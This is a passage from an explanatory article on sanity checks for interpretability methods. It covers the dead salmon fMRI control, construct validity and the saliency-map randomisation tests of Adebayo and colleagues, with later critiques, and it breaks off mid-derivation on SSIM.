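# Sensitivity checks: testing whether interpretability and evaluation methods measure what they claim to measure

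## Background: what it means for a measurement to track its target

A sensitivity check tests a measuring method by changing or removing the property it should measure and seeing whether the measurement changes too. In artificial intelligence (AI), these tests are usually called "sanity checks", and researchers run them on two families of methods. Interpretability methods are tools for explaining how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Evaluations score a model for an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, or a tendency, such as deceiving its users. In both families, researchers often have no independent right answer to compare the results with, so a method can be wrong while its results still look sensible.

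A thermometer whose needle has jammed at 20 °C gives the correct temperature in any room at 20 °C. Someone who uses it in a house kept at that temperature won't notice the fault until a room gets cold and the needle doesn't move. A plausible reading is therefore weak evidence that an instrument works, because a broken one can give the same reading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found a fault of this kind in some popular methods for explaining image classifiers. The pictures these methods produced barely changed after the experimenters replaced everything the classifier had learned with random numbers.

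### Four cases and two failures

A measurement's target is the property it is meant to measure. From one measurement to the next, the target may change or stay the same, and so may the reading.

| | The reading changes | The reading stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The target changes** | Correct: the room cools and the needle falls | Failure: the room cools and the needle is jammed |
| **The target stays the same** | Failure: sunlight falls on the thermometer and the needle rises, though the air is no warmer | Correct: the room stays as it was and so does the needle |

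A measure can fail to respond to its target, like a thermometer with a jammed needle, or it can respond to something else, like a thermometer in the sun. One instrument can have both faults, and a test for one may miss the other. A needle that moves at random doesn't respond to temperature, but its reading will usually have changed by the time the room has cooled, so it would pass a check for movement alone.

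Laboratories guard against the two failures with two kinds of control. In a negative control, the tester knows the target is absent, so a sound measure should detect nothing. For example, a virus laboratory runs its test on clean water. In a positive control, such as water with virus added, the tester knows the target is present, so a sound measure should detect it. Sometimes the tester has to build the negative control. A system built to lack the target is called a null model, and for a neural network this is usually an untrained network of the same design.

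### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), describes perhaps the best-known negative control of recent decades, an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which neuroscientists use as a stand-in for brain activity, in small blocks of the scanned volume called voxels. The experimenters showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then ran an ordinary analysis, testing each voxel separately for a difference between the photograph periods and the rest periods. Their threshold was p < 0.001, meaning that a voxel with no real response has less than one chance in a thousand of crossing it. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 crossed it, and several of them formed a cluster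 inside the fish's brain cavity.

Chance explains most of this result. More than 8,000 tests, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, should produce about eight false alarms. The analysis also blurs the image slightly, which makes neighbouring voxels vary together, so false alarms tend to cluster and look like an active region. Standard corrections for running many tests limit either the probability of any false alarm across the whole set or the expected share of false alarms among the hits. With either correction, the salmon's apparent activity disappeared, even when the experimenters relaxed the limit to 0.25.

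In a later journal paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many researchers used these corrections. Of 260 suitable fMRI studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008, 193 used them, compared with 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session.

The dead salmon is a strong negative control because any activity found in it had to come from noise and the analysis. But it tests only for false positives. An analysis that never found activity in any brain would have passed, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the strictest of the common corrections can eliminate real effects in fMRI data. Only a positive control would show that an analysis misses real effects.

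*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the researchers know the system contains no relevant mechanism. Its small demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with all its learned values replaced by random ones. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, searched its internal numbers and, without statistical correction, found some that correlated with whether the review was favourable.

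That case is easy, as the paper admits, because standard corrections remove it. Effects that are well above chance but no larger in the trained network than in a randomised one are harder to deal with. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove them, so the researcher needs a null model for comparison. These are easier to make in AI than in neuroscience, because nobody can grow a brain with normal anatomy that has never learned anything, but a researcher can randomise a whole network, randomise a single block, or take a copy from halfway through training. Each of these null models lacks something different, and it is important to state what. For example, the words of a film review still pass through a random network, so a researcher who finds traces of the review's mood there can correctly say that the information is present, but would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned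 to work out the mood.

### Validity in psychology

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier, since nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly and compare it with a questionnaire score. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) describes the evidence such a questionnaire needs. They define a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to be reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute. In their worked example, scores on a test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (a correlation of 0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. Other correlations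 favour anxiety. X correlates at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which should be related to a measure of ambition. None of these correlations is enough on its own to establish what X measures. Researchers still disagree about how to assemble such evidence for AI benchmarks.

Cronbach and Meehl gave particular weight to experimental interventions. For example, if coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test, the rise counts in the test's favour if the pupils also do better in school, but against it if they have only become better at taking tests. They also mention the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze test was therefore the better measure of planning.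 This is effectively a sensitivity check, and like all such checks it assumes that the intervention changed the target, in this case that the surgery damaged the patients' ability to plan.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes it from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible. Two thermometers stuck at the same reading are reliable in this sense, even though neither tracks the temperature. The paper reprints data on schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. At least one of the two methods was measuring something other than courtesy, or mostly noise.

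Discriminant validity requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of other things. In the same data, the classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, not far below the .82 reliability of the courtesy ratings themselves, probably because children who liked a classmate rated everything about them highly. Campbell and Fiske argued that every score mixes the trait with the method, and that separating the two takes several traits, each measured by several methods. The classic example of a measure that lacked discriminant validity is a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, while their correlations with subtests of general mental alertness in the same formats were .31, .48 and .47. The data therefore gave no grounds for treating what the social subtests had in common as a separate ability.

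This evidence consists largely of correlations, and Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that correlation is the wrong relation. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. For example, a kitchen clock may agree with the hall clock all day, but it does not measure the hall clock, because it would keep running if the hall clock stopped. Psychologists had long avoided such causal language, which Eronen attributes partly to the influence of logical positivism, a philosophical movement that distrusted claims about anything unobservable.

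The causal account is the rationale for sensitivity checks. If a measure is valid when changes in its target change its result, the direct test is to change the target and measure again. Psychologists can rarely do this because they cannot reset a person's intelligence and retest them, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can alter it freely.

The definition leaves open how much of the variation in the attribute must affect the score. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers a strict reading, on which all variations in the attribute, and only those, must change the score. No real test meets this standard. An intelligence test has a finite number of questions, so it misses small differences, and its scores also depend on motivation and mood. The loose reading, on which some variation in the attribute must cause some variation in the score, is too permissive. Cold weather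 increases heating use, which raises the gas bill, so the gas bill would count as a valid measure of temperature. Larroulet Philippi concludes that validity depends on what the researcher wants the measurement for. The "all" and "only" requirements correspond to the two failures in the table, and his argument suggests treating both failures as matters of degree. A check can show how strongly a measure responds to its target and to other things, but whether that response is good enough depends on the use.

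### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. It works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights $W$, adds a list of biases $b$, and passes the result through a simple function $\phi$ to the next layer. With $m$ layers the whole network is

$$f(x) = W^m\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\cdots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\cdots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m,$$

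where $x$ is the input, such as the pixel values of an image. The weights and biases together are the parameters. The most common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The numbers that the layers produce on the way from input to output are the network's activations. An image classifier gives one output per class, and $f_c(x)$ denotes its score for class $c$, say "dog".

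Before training, the programmer sets the parameters to random numbers (random initialisation). Training then adjusts them in many small steps so that the outputs fit a set of examples. The parameters therefore contain what the network has learned. The untrained network has the same layers and ReLUs but has learned nothing, so it can serve as a null model.

### Attribution methods

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its influence on the network's output. For an image, the parts are usually pixels, and a saliency map displays their scores over the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain why there are no known correct scores to check against. A prediction is a single number and an image has thousands of pixels, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to the same prediction, and "importance" has no rigorous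 definition to pick one. Designers therefore start from conditions that good scores should meet. One is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output for some neutral input. Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy such conditions and still give useless explanations.

The simplest method takes the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to each input value:

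$$a_i=\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A gradient saliency map is meant to show which pixels would change the model's score most if someone altered them slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* illustrates this with the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$. With weights 3 and −1, the explanation is (3, −1). Changing the weights changes the explanation, so the gradient necessarily tracks the parameters in this model.

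Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input value itself:

$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. It aims to show how much each pixel contributed to the score, whereas the gradient alone shows only how sensitive the score is to each pixel. For the input (1, 2), a linear model with weights (3, −1) and no bias gives contributions of (3, −2), which add up to the output, 1. The contributions also add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases.

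Both methods break down where a function has levelled off. Take $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give $x$ a score of zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline $\hat x$, often a black image, and adding up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

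$$a_i=(x_i-\hat x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(\hat x+\alpha(x-\hat x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

It is designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the pixels' scores add up to the whole difference $f_c(x)-f_c(\hat x)$. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half. The average slope is therefore ½, and $x$ gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1.

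SmoothGrad addresses a more visual complaint, that gradient maps of real images look speckled. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$a=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $\nabla f_c$ is the list of all the slopes and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The aim is to show influences that persist across nearby images and suppress those that hold only at one exact point.

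Guided backpropagation changes the way a computer calculates the gradient. The ordinary calculation, backpropagation, sends a signal backwards from the output through each layer. At a ReLU that received the number $z$ on the way forward, the signal $R$ coming back passes if $z$ was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the signal itself be positive:

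$$R_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } z>0 \text{ and } R>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Guided backpropagation is meant to give a clean picture of the input pattern that pushes the score up, but, as Wang and colleagues note, it cannot show what pushes the score down. For $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), the gradient is (1, −1) and guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). If the second term were multiplied by 100, the gradient would be (1, −100), but guided backpropagation would still give (1, 0).

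Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, works with coarser units than pixels. Image networks commonly contain convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns all over the image and record where each one occurs. The last such layer produces a set of grids $A_1,\dots,A_K$, one for each pattern. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight $\omega_k$, the average slope of the class score with respect to the grid's $Z$ cells, and adds the weighted grids together:

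$$\omega_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad a=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_kA_k\Big).$$

The result is a blurry patch meant to show which region of the image supports the class. Because the patch lacks detail, some users enlarge it to the image's size and multiply it pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

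## Randomising the model and its labels: the 2018 experiments on saliency maps

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and five co-authors at Google Brain tested which attribution methods depend on what a network has learned. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describes two tests. In the parameter test, they replace a trained network's parameters with random numbers and compare the method's saliency maps from before and after. In the label test, they train a fresh copy of the network on images with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps look the same either way, they can't be showing what the trained network learned.

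### Scrambling the parameters

The experiments on photographs used Inception v3, a publicly available convolutional network that sorts pictures into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Its five highest-scoring classes included the right one for 93.9% of test photographs. The experimenters also trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. One design had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and recognised 99.2% of the MNIST test digits. The other, a multilayer perceptron, had no convolutional layers and recognised 98.7%.

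Cascading randomisation replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The experimenters first randomised the layer that computes the class scores, left the layers below it unchanged, and redrew the saliency map for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, redrew the map, and continued until no learned parameters remained. Because each block of Inception v3 contains many filters, they randomised that network a whole block at a time, in 17 steps. They drew the random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

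The classifier becomes useless at the first step, because the layer that turned its internal features into class scores is now random, but the lower layers still contain everything they learned. A map that changes early in the cascade therefore depends on the upper layers. A map that changes late is harder to interpret, because by then all the layers above are random too. Independent randomisation avoids this problem by scrambling one layer at a time. The experimenters keep all the other layers at their trained values, draw the map, and restore the scrambled layer before moving on to the next.

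### Comparing two maps

The experimenters rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1 and drew it in two ways. One version shows absolute values, meaning how strongly each pixel affects the score in either direction. The other uses different colours for pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it.

To put a number on the similarity, they relied mainly on Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. If $r_i$ is the rank of pixel $i$ in one map and $s_i$ its rank in the other, with tied pixels sharing their average rank, then

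$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that the orders have no linear relation. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a short earlier paper by four of the same authors, chose this measure because a map is useful mainly for ranking the parts of the input by relevance. It averaged the correlation over 200 images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten very different classes, such as banjos and scuba diving.

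The full study calculates Spearman's correlation both on absolute values and on signed values, and the difference turns out to matter a great deal. For ImageNet it adds two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index, SSIM, slides a small window over both maps and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The histogram-of-gradients measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records which way the light-to-dark transitions run in each cell, and correlates the two records. ("Gradient" here means a change of brightness across the picture, not the slope of a class score.)

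To give these scores a baseline, the experimenters compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure random noise. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero, so high values are not an artifact of the formulas. But noise is an easy comparison because it is unrelated to the photograph. Two maps of the same bird may resemble each other simply because both contain a bird, and the comparison with noise does not show how much resemblance to expect from that alone. Researchers have since disputed the measures, especially SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the same cascade on a newer set of methods and deliberately leaves out SSIM.

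### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed as the cascade moved down through the network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* counts both methods as passing. For Grad-CAM, though, the result depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed. This may be because Grad-CAM draws smooth patches, and two smooth patches look alike in most small windows wherever they are. The gradient's result was also less clear in the earlier paper, where Adebayo and colleagues saw its rank correlation drop at first and then hold remarkably steady while they randomised the middle blocks. By the lower layers, however, it had changed more than any other method's.

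Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly failed. In the results as first published, their maps showed "no change" at any stage, on any of the networks. The appendix adds a medical example, a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random parameters, so a doctor could not have used such a map to check whether the network relied on the right bones.

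The authors later corrected the strongest form of this finding in a note posted with the code for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They explained that guided backpropagation ignores the parameters of the higher layers but not those of the lower ones. Randomising the lower layers does distort the map, though even a fully random network produces a map that closely resembles the input image. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the cascade on VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, and again found that guided backpropagation was insensitive to the higher layers. They found the same insensitivity in several other methods that also alter the backward calculation and keep mostly positive signals.

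Guided Grad-CAM's failure comes partly from guided backpropagation, since its map is the Grad-CAM patch multiplied by the guided backpropagation map. There may also have been a fault in the code. A reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted draft looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. They should have differed, because the product must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM patch is zero. This does not affect the result for guided backpropagation, but the separate result for Guided Grad-CAM deserves less weight.

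Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. In the main example from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible in both maps after several blocks had been randomised. Spearman's correlation on absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM and the histogram measure. On signed values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still marked roughly the same pixels as important, but the direction in which each pixel supposedly pushed the score had become arbitrary.

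Independent randomisation, which randomises one layer at a time, gave similar results. The guided methods' maps hardly changed whichever layer was randomised, with the same reservation about the lowest layers, and the outline of the input remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input. It is therefore unlikely that the cascade's results arose only because random layers accumulated.

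In an earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues offered a conjecture that fits most of these results. If the network is written as $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$, where $g$ stands for the lower layers with parameters $\gamma$ and $f$ for the upper layers with parameters $\theta$, they suggested that the maps depend mostly on $g(x;\gamma)$. Lower layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and the architecture of convolutional networks makes this largely true even before training. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which a simple classifier read the activations of an untrained convolutional network and misclassified only about 2% of MNIST test digits.

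### Four pixels

Multiplying by the input is enough to produce the split between signed and absolute correlations, as a four-pixel example shows. The classifier is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and the image is $x=(0,0,5,4)$, so the first two pixels are black. Replacing the trained weights $(1,-2,3,-1)$ with the random weights $(4,1,-2,1)$ lowers the score from 11 to −6.

| Method | Map with trained weights | Map with random weights | Spearman, absolute values | Spearman, signed values |
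|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −2, 3, −1) | (4, 1, −2, 1) | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0, 15, −4) | (0, 0, −10, 4) | +1 | −1 |

For gradient × input, the absolute values are (0, 0, 15, 4) before and (0, 0, 10, 4) after. The third pixel ranks first in both, the fourth ranks second, and the two black pixels tie for last, so the rank correlation is +1. With the signs restored, the third pixel goes from the strongest support for the class to the strongest evidence against it. The fourth moves the opposite way and the black pixels stay in the middle, so the correlation is −1. A user who looks only at where the map is bright would conclude that nothing had changed. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers here, because a linear model has the same slope all along the path.

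The gradient map contains only the weights. Their absolute values, (1, 2, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 2, 1), have the ranks (1.5, 3, 4, 1.5) and (4, 1.5, 3, 1.5). The average rank is 2.5, so the numerator of the formula is −0.25, the denominator is 4.5, and the correlation is about −0.06.

The signed correlation of −1 arose by chance because there are so few pixels. A new random weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the sign of the old one. Over thousands of pixels, the old and new signs agree about half the time, so the signed correlation is close to zero, as it was on Inception v3.

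The absolute correlation stays high for a reason that logarithms make visible. For a pixel with value $x_i$ and slope $g_i$,

$$\log|x_ig_i|=\log|x_i|+\log|g_i|.$$

Randomising the network replaces the second term and leaves the first alone. If the old and new slopes are independent of each other and of the image, and equally spread out, the ordinary correlation between the two log-maps is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|g|)}.$$

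The two maps agree more when the pixel values vary more relative to the slopes, whatever the network has learned. In the extreme case, black pixels score zero under every network, so the maps for a mostly black image, such as an MNIST digit, agree at most pixels.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this directly, without using a network. The researchers took ImageNet photographs, multiplied each one pixel by pixel by each of two unrelated random vectors, and compared the two products. The photograph dominated both products, so they remained similar even when the random vectors were very different. The researchers concluded that methods of this type could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient looks like noise, as it usually does. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, show the same effect in a trained network. They gave an MNIST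 classifier a handwritten 3 and drew gradient × input maps for several possible answers. The 3 is clearly visible in every map, including those meant to explain the scores for 5 and 7.

One reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* thought the real defect was multiplying by the input, which gives a special role to pixels whose value is zero. In MNIST that makes some sense, because zero means that the pen never touched the spot, but in a photograph there is no reason for a black pixel to count for less than a grey or white one. On this view, the outline survives because the methods use a bad reference point, and people had grounds to avoid them before anyone randomised a network. The two criticisms are compatible, since the reviewer's explains an effect that the randomisation test can reveal to someone who had not thought of the cause.

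### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, the experimenters randomly shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They then trained networks on this data until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images, which neural networks can do by memorising each image. On new images the networks did no better than guessing, because there was no rule to learn. The experimenters then produced saliency maps for the same test images from a network trained on the true labels and one trained on the shuffled labels.

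This null model differs from the scrambled network because a network trained on shuffled labels has learned a great deal, though nothing about what distinguishes a 7 from other digits. The test checks whether a map reflects the relation between images and labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives an example from medical imaging. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrained the network, and got the same maps as before, the original maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

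The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM's patches also changed and broke into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation's map changed this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer who couldn't compare it with the original would have found it plausible. In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, many signs flipped but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sound explanation of a working classifier, even though the network cannot recognise digits.

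The label test gives weaker grounds for rejecting a method than the parameter test, because even a perfectly faithful method might fail it. A reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorise the image. To remember one particular 7, a network presumably has to look at the pen strokes, which it also needs to recognise 7s in general. A faithful method would then highlight the strokes both in the network trained on true labels and in the one trained on random labels. The reviewer still hoped to see some difference, and after the authors replied, still thought the paper lacked a thorough discussion of the test. The evidence from the label test is also narrower, since it comes only from small networks and small pictures with plain backgrounds, where there is little to highlight except the outline of the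 object.

### A picture made without a model

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks where brightness changes sharply. It uses only the image, with no classifier or training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline, the eye and the edge of the wing, which a person might also draw if asked what makes the picture a bird.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows the output of an edge detector next to saliency maps for a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, and some of the maps closely resemble it. Guided backpropagation and its variants came closest to the edge detector by SSIM, and their maps also changed least under randomisation. The experimenters then blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the results looked much like the maps of the full photograph. The authors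 suggest that some saliency methods amount to image processing that needs no trained model. They also warn of confirmation bias, because a viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird will take any outline of the bird as the reason for the answer "bird".

Reviewers of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objected to part of this, with good reason, because neural networks do use edges. A faithful map of a network that relies on outlines would also look like an outline. For a network with a single convolutional layer, which is little more than an edge detector followed by a sum, a map of edges may be correct. A map can therefore resemble an edge detector's output and still be faithful. But an attractive outline is no evidence that a map depends on the model, since an edge detector can produce one without access to the model. Testing whether a particular map depends on the model requires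 changing the model and checking whether the map changes.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for the pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output, and acknowledges that the resulting masks can resemble edges. To test whether the masks were merely edges, the experimenters randomised all the model's parameters and recomputed the masks for 100 ImageNet images. The old and new masks had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected shared only about 4% of their combined area. For an edge detector, these figures would have been 1 and 100%.

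### What a failed test rules out

The argument that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* builds on these results is narrower than its reputation. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output as it was. Let $E(f,x)$ be the map that a method draws for model $f$ and image $x$, and let $T$ be some change to the model. The method is invariant to $T$ if

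$$E(T(f),x)=E(f,x).$$

A person who sees only the map then cannot tell $f$ from $T(f)$, so the method is unfit for any task that requires telling them apart. Debugging is the clearest example. Suppose a software error resets the top layers of a classifier to random numbers just before use, a fault that Adebayo and colleagues list among the bugs a map might be expected to reveal. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map with and without this fault, so it cannot help someone find the error.

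Whether an invariance is a defect depends on the task. Renumbering the units inside a layer changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes, so a good method should ignore it. Even a map that ignores all learned parameters may still reflect the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the programmer chose. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* accepts such maps for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough. A reviewer of the paper therefore asked for "model parameters" in places where the draft had "properties of the model". The abstract kept the stronger claim that some methods are independent of the model, which goes beyond what the experiments show.

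The equation also describes an ideal case in which the maps don't change at all, whereas in the experiments they hardly changed. A computer might detect small differences that a person would miss, so strictly the conclusion applies to people who look at the maps. It is also only as reliable as the measure used to compare them.

Passing both tests shows only that a method's output changes when the model or its labels are randomised. A program that drew fresh random dots each time would also pass. Adebayo wrote in his slides on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the checks "don't tell if a method is good, just if it is invariant". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, likewise treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient, and adds that a method can pass both and still be uninformative for practical tasks.

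Within a year, Gupta and Arora had engineered a version of gradient × input that passes, by adding a competition between labels. It computes a map for every possible label and keeps a pixel only if its score for the chosen label is the most positive or most negative of all its scores. In a scrambled network, every label is equally likely to give a pixel its most extreme score, so with ImageNet's thousand classes almost every pixel goes blank and the map changes dramatically. In a trained network, the predicted label's score is usually well above the rest, and much of its map survives. Gupta and Arora give theoretical reasons to think that the surviving pixels carry a fair share of the score. But passing the test doesn't show this, because the scrambled network's map would be just as blank if the wrong pixels survived in the trained network.

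## Experiments that put the randomisation test itself to the test

The score in a randomisation test is meant to measure how far a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Critics have identified four other factors that can affect it: how the experimenter prepares the maps before comparing them, how noisy the maps are, which layers are randomised first, and which task the network performs. These objections differ a good deal in how much of the 2018 result they overturn.

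### Signs and black pixels

Within months, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) published the first reply, *A Note About*, to the short paper that preceded *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had a stake in the result because they had co-invented integrated gradients, one of the methods that had done badly. They repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST digits and traced the bad result to two choices in the analysis.

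One was the use of absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.0. The other was to include the black background, where every pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned. It makes up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. If a share $k$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the absolute scores of the remaining pixels are unrelated, Spearman's correlation for a large image is

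$$\rho=\frac{3k}{3k+(1-k)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 for $k=0.5$ and 0.98 for $k=0.8$. Almost any two networks would therefore have produced the near-perfect correlation on MNIST.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels but went back to absolute values. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the plateau, they multiplied digits by unrelated random vectors and compared the products, which correlated at 0.424 on average. Multiplication by the input, without any learned parameters, thus produces about as much similarity as remained after randomisation.

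This objection applies more to the first paper than to the second, because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports signed correlations, and they too fell to almost zero. The remaining dispute is about what people see. When Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly flipped from supporting the class to opposing it. A user who sees only absolute values would miss that. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that more work was needed on how to draw the maps, and did not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy.

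The choice of similarity measure matters as much as the signs. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascade on an Inception network using integrated gradients with and without the usual multiplication by the input. Removing the multiplication cut SSIM roughly in half, but it made almost no difference to Spearman's correlation, which fell close to zero at the first step for both versions.

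Cosine similarity, which multiplies two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the maps' overall sizes, can mislead even more. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on classifying medical images, reports a cosine of 0.963 between its model's built-in explanation maps before and after full randomisation. That looks like a failure, but the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine is high because the maps are smooth and never negative. If two unrelated maps have the same average score $m$ and the same standard deviation $s$, their cosine is about $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$, which is already 0.96 when $s$ is a fifth of $m$.

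### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map can get an excellent score by containing no information at all. Their main theorem concerns SSIM. Within one small window, let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average scores in the two maps, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, and $c$ their covariance, which is zero when the two patterns have no linear relation. SSIM is then the product of two fractions:

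$$\mathrm{SSIM}=L\,P,\qquad L=\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2},\qquad P=\frac{C_2+2c}{C_2+v_A+v_B},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first fraction compares the averages and cannot exceed 1 in size, because $2|ab|\le a^2+b^2$. The second compares the patterns. As long as the covariance isn't negative, the second fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, and the whole expression is then at most

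$$\frac{C_2}{v_A+v_B+C_2}.$$

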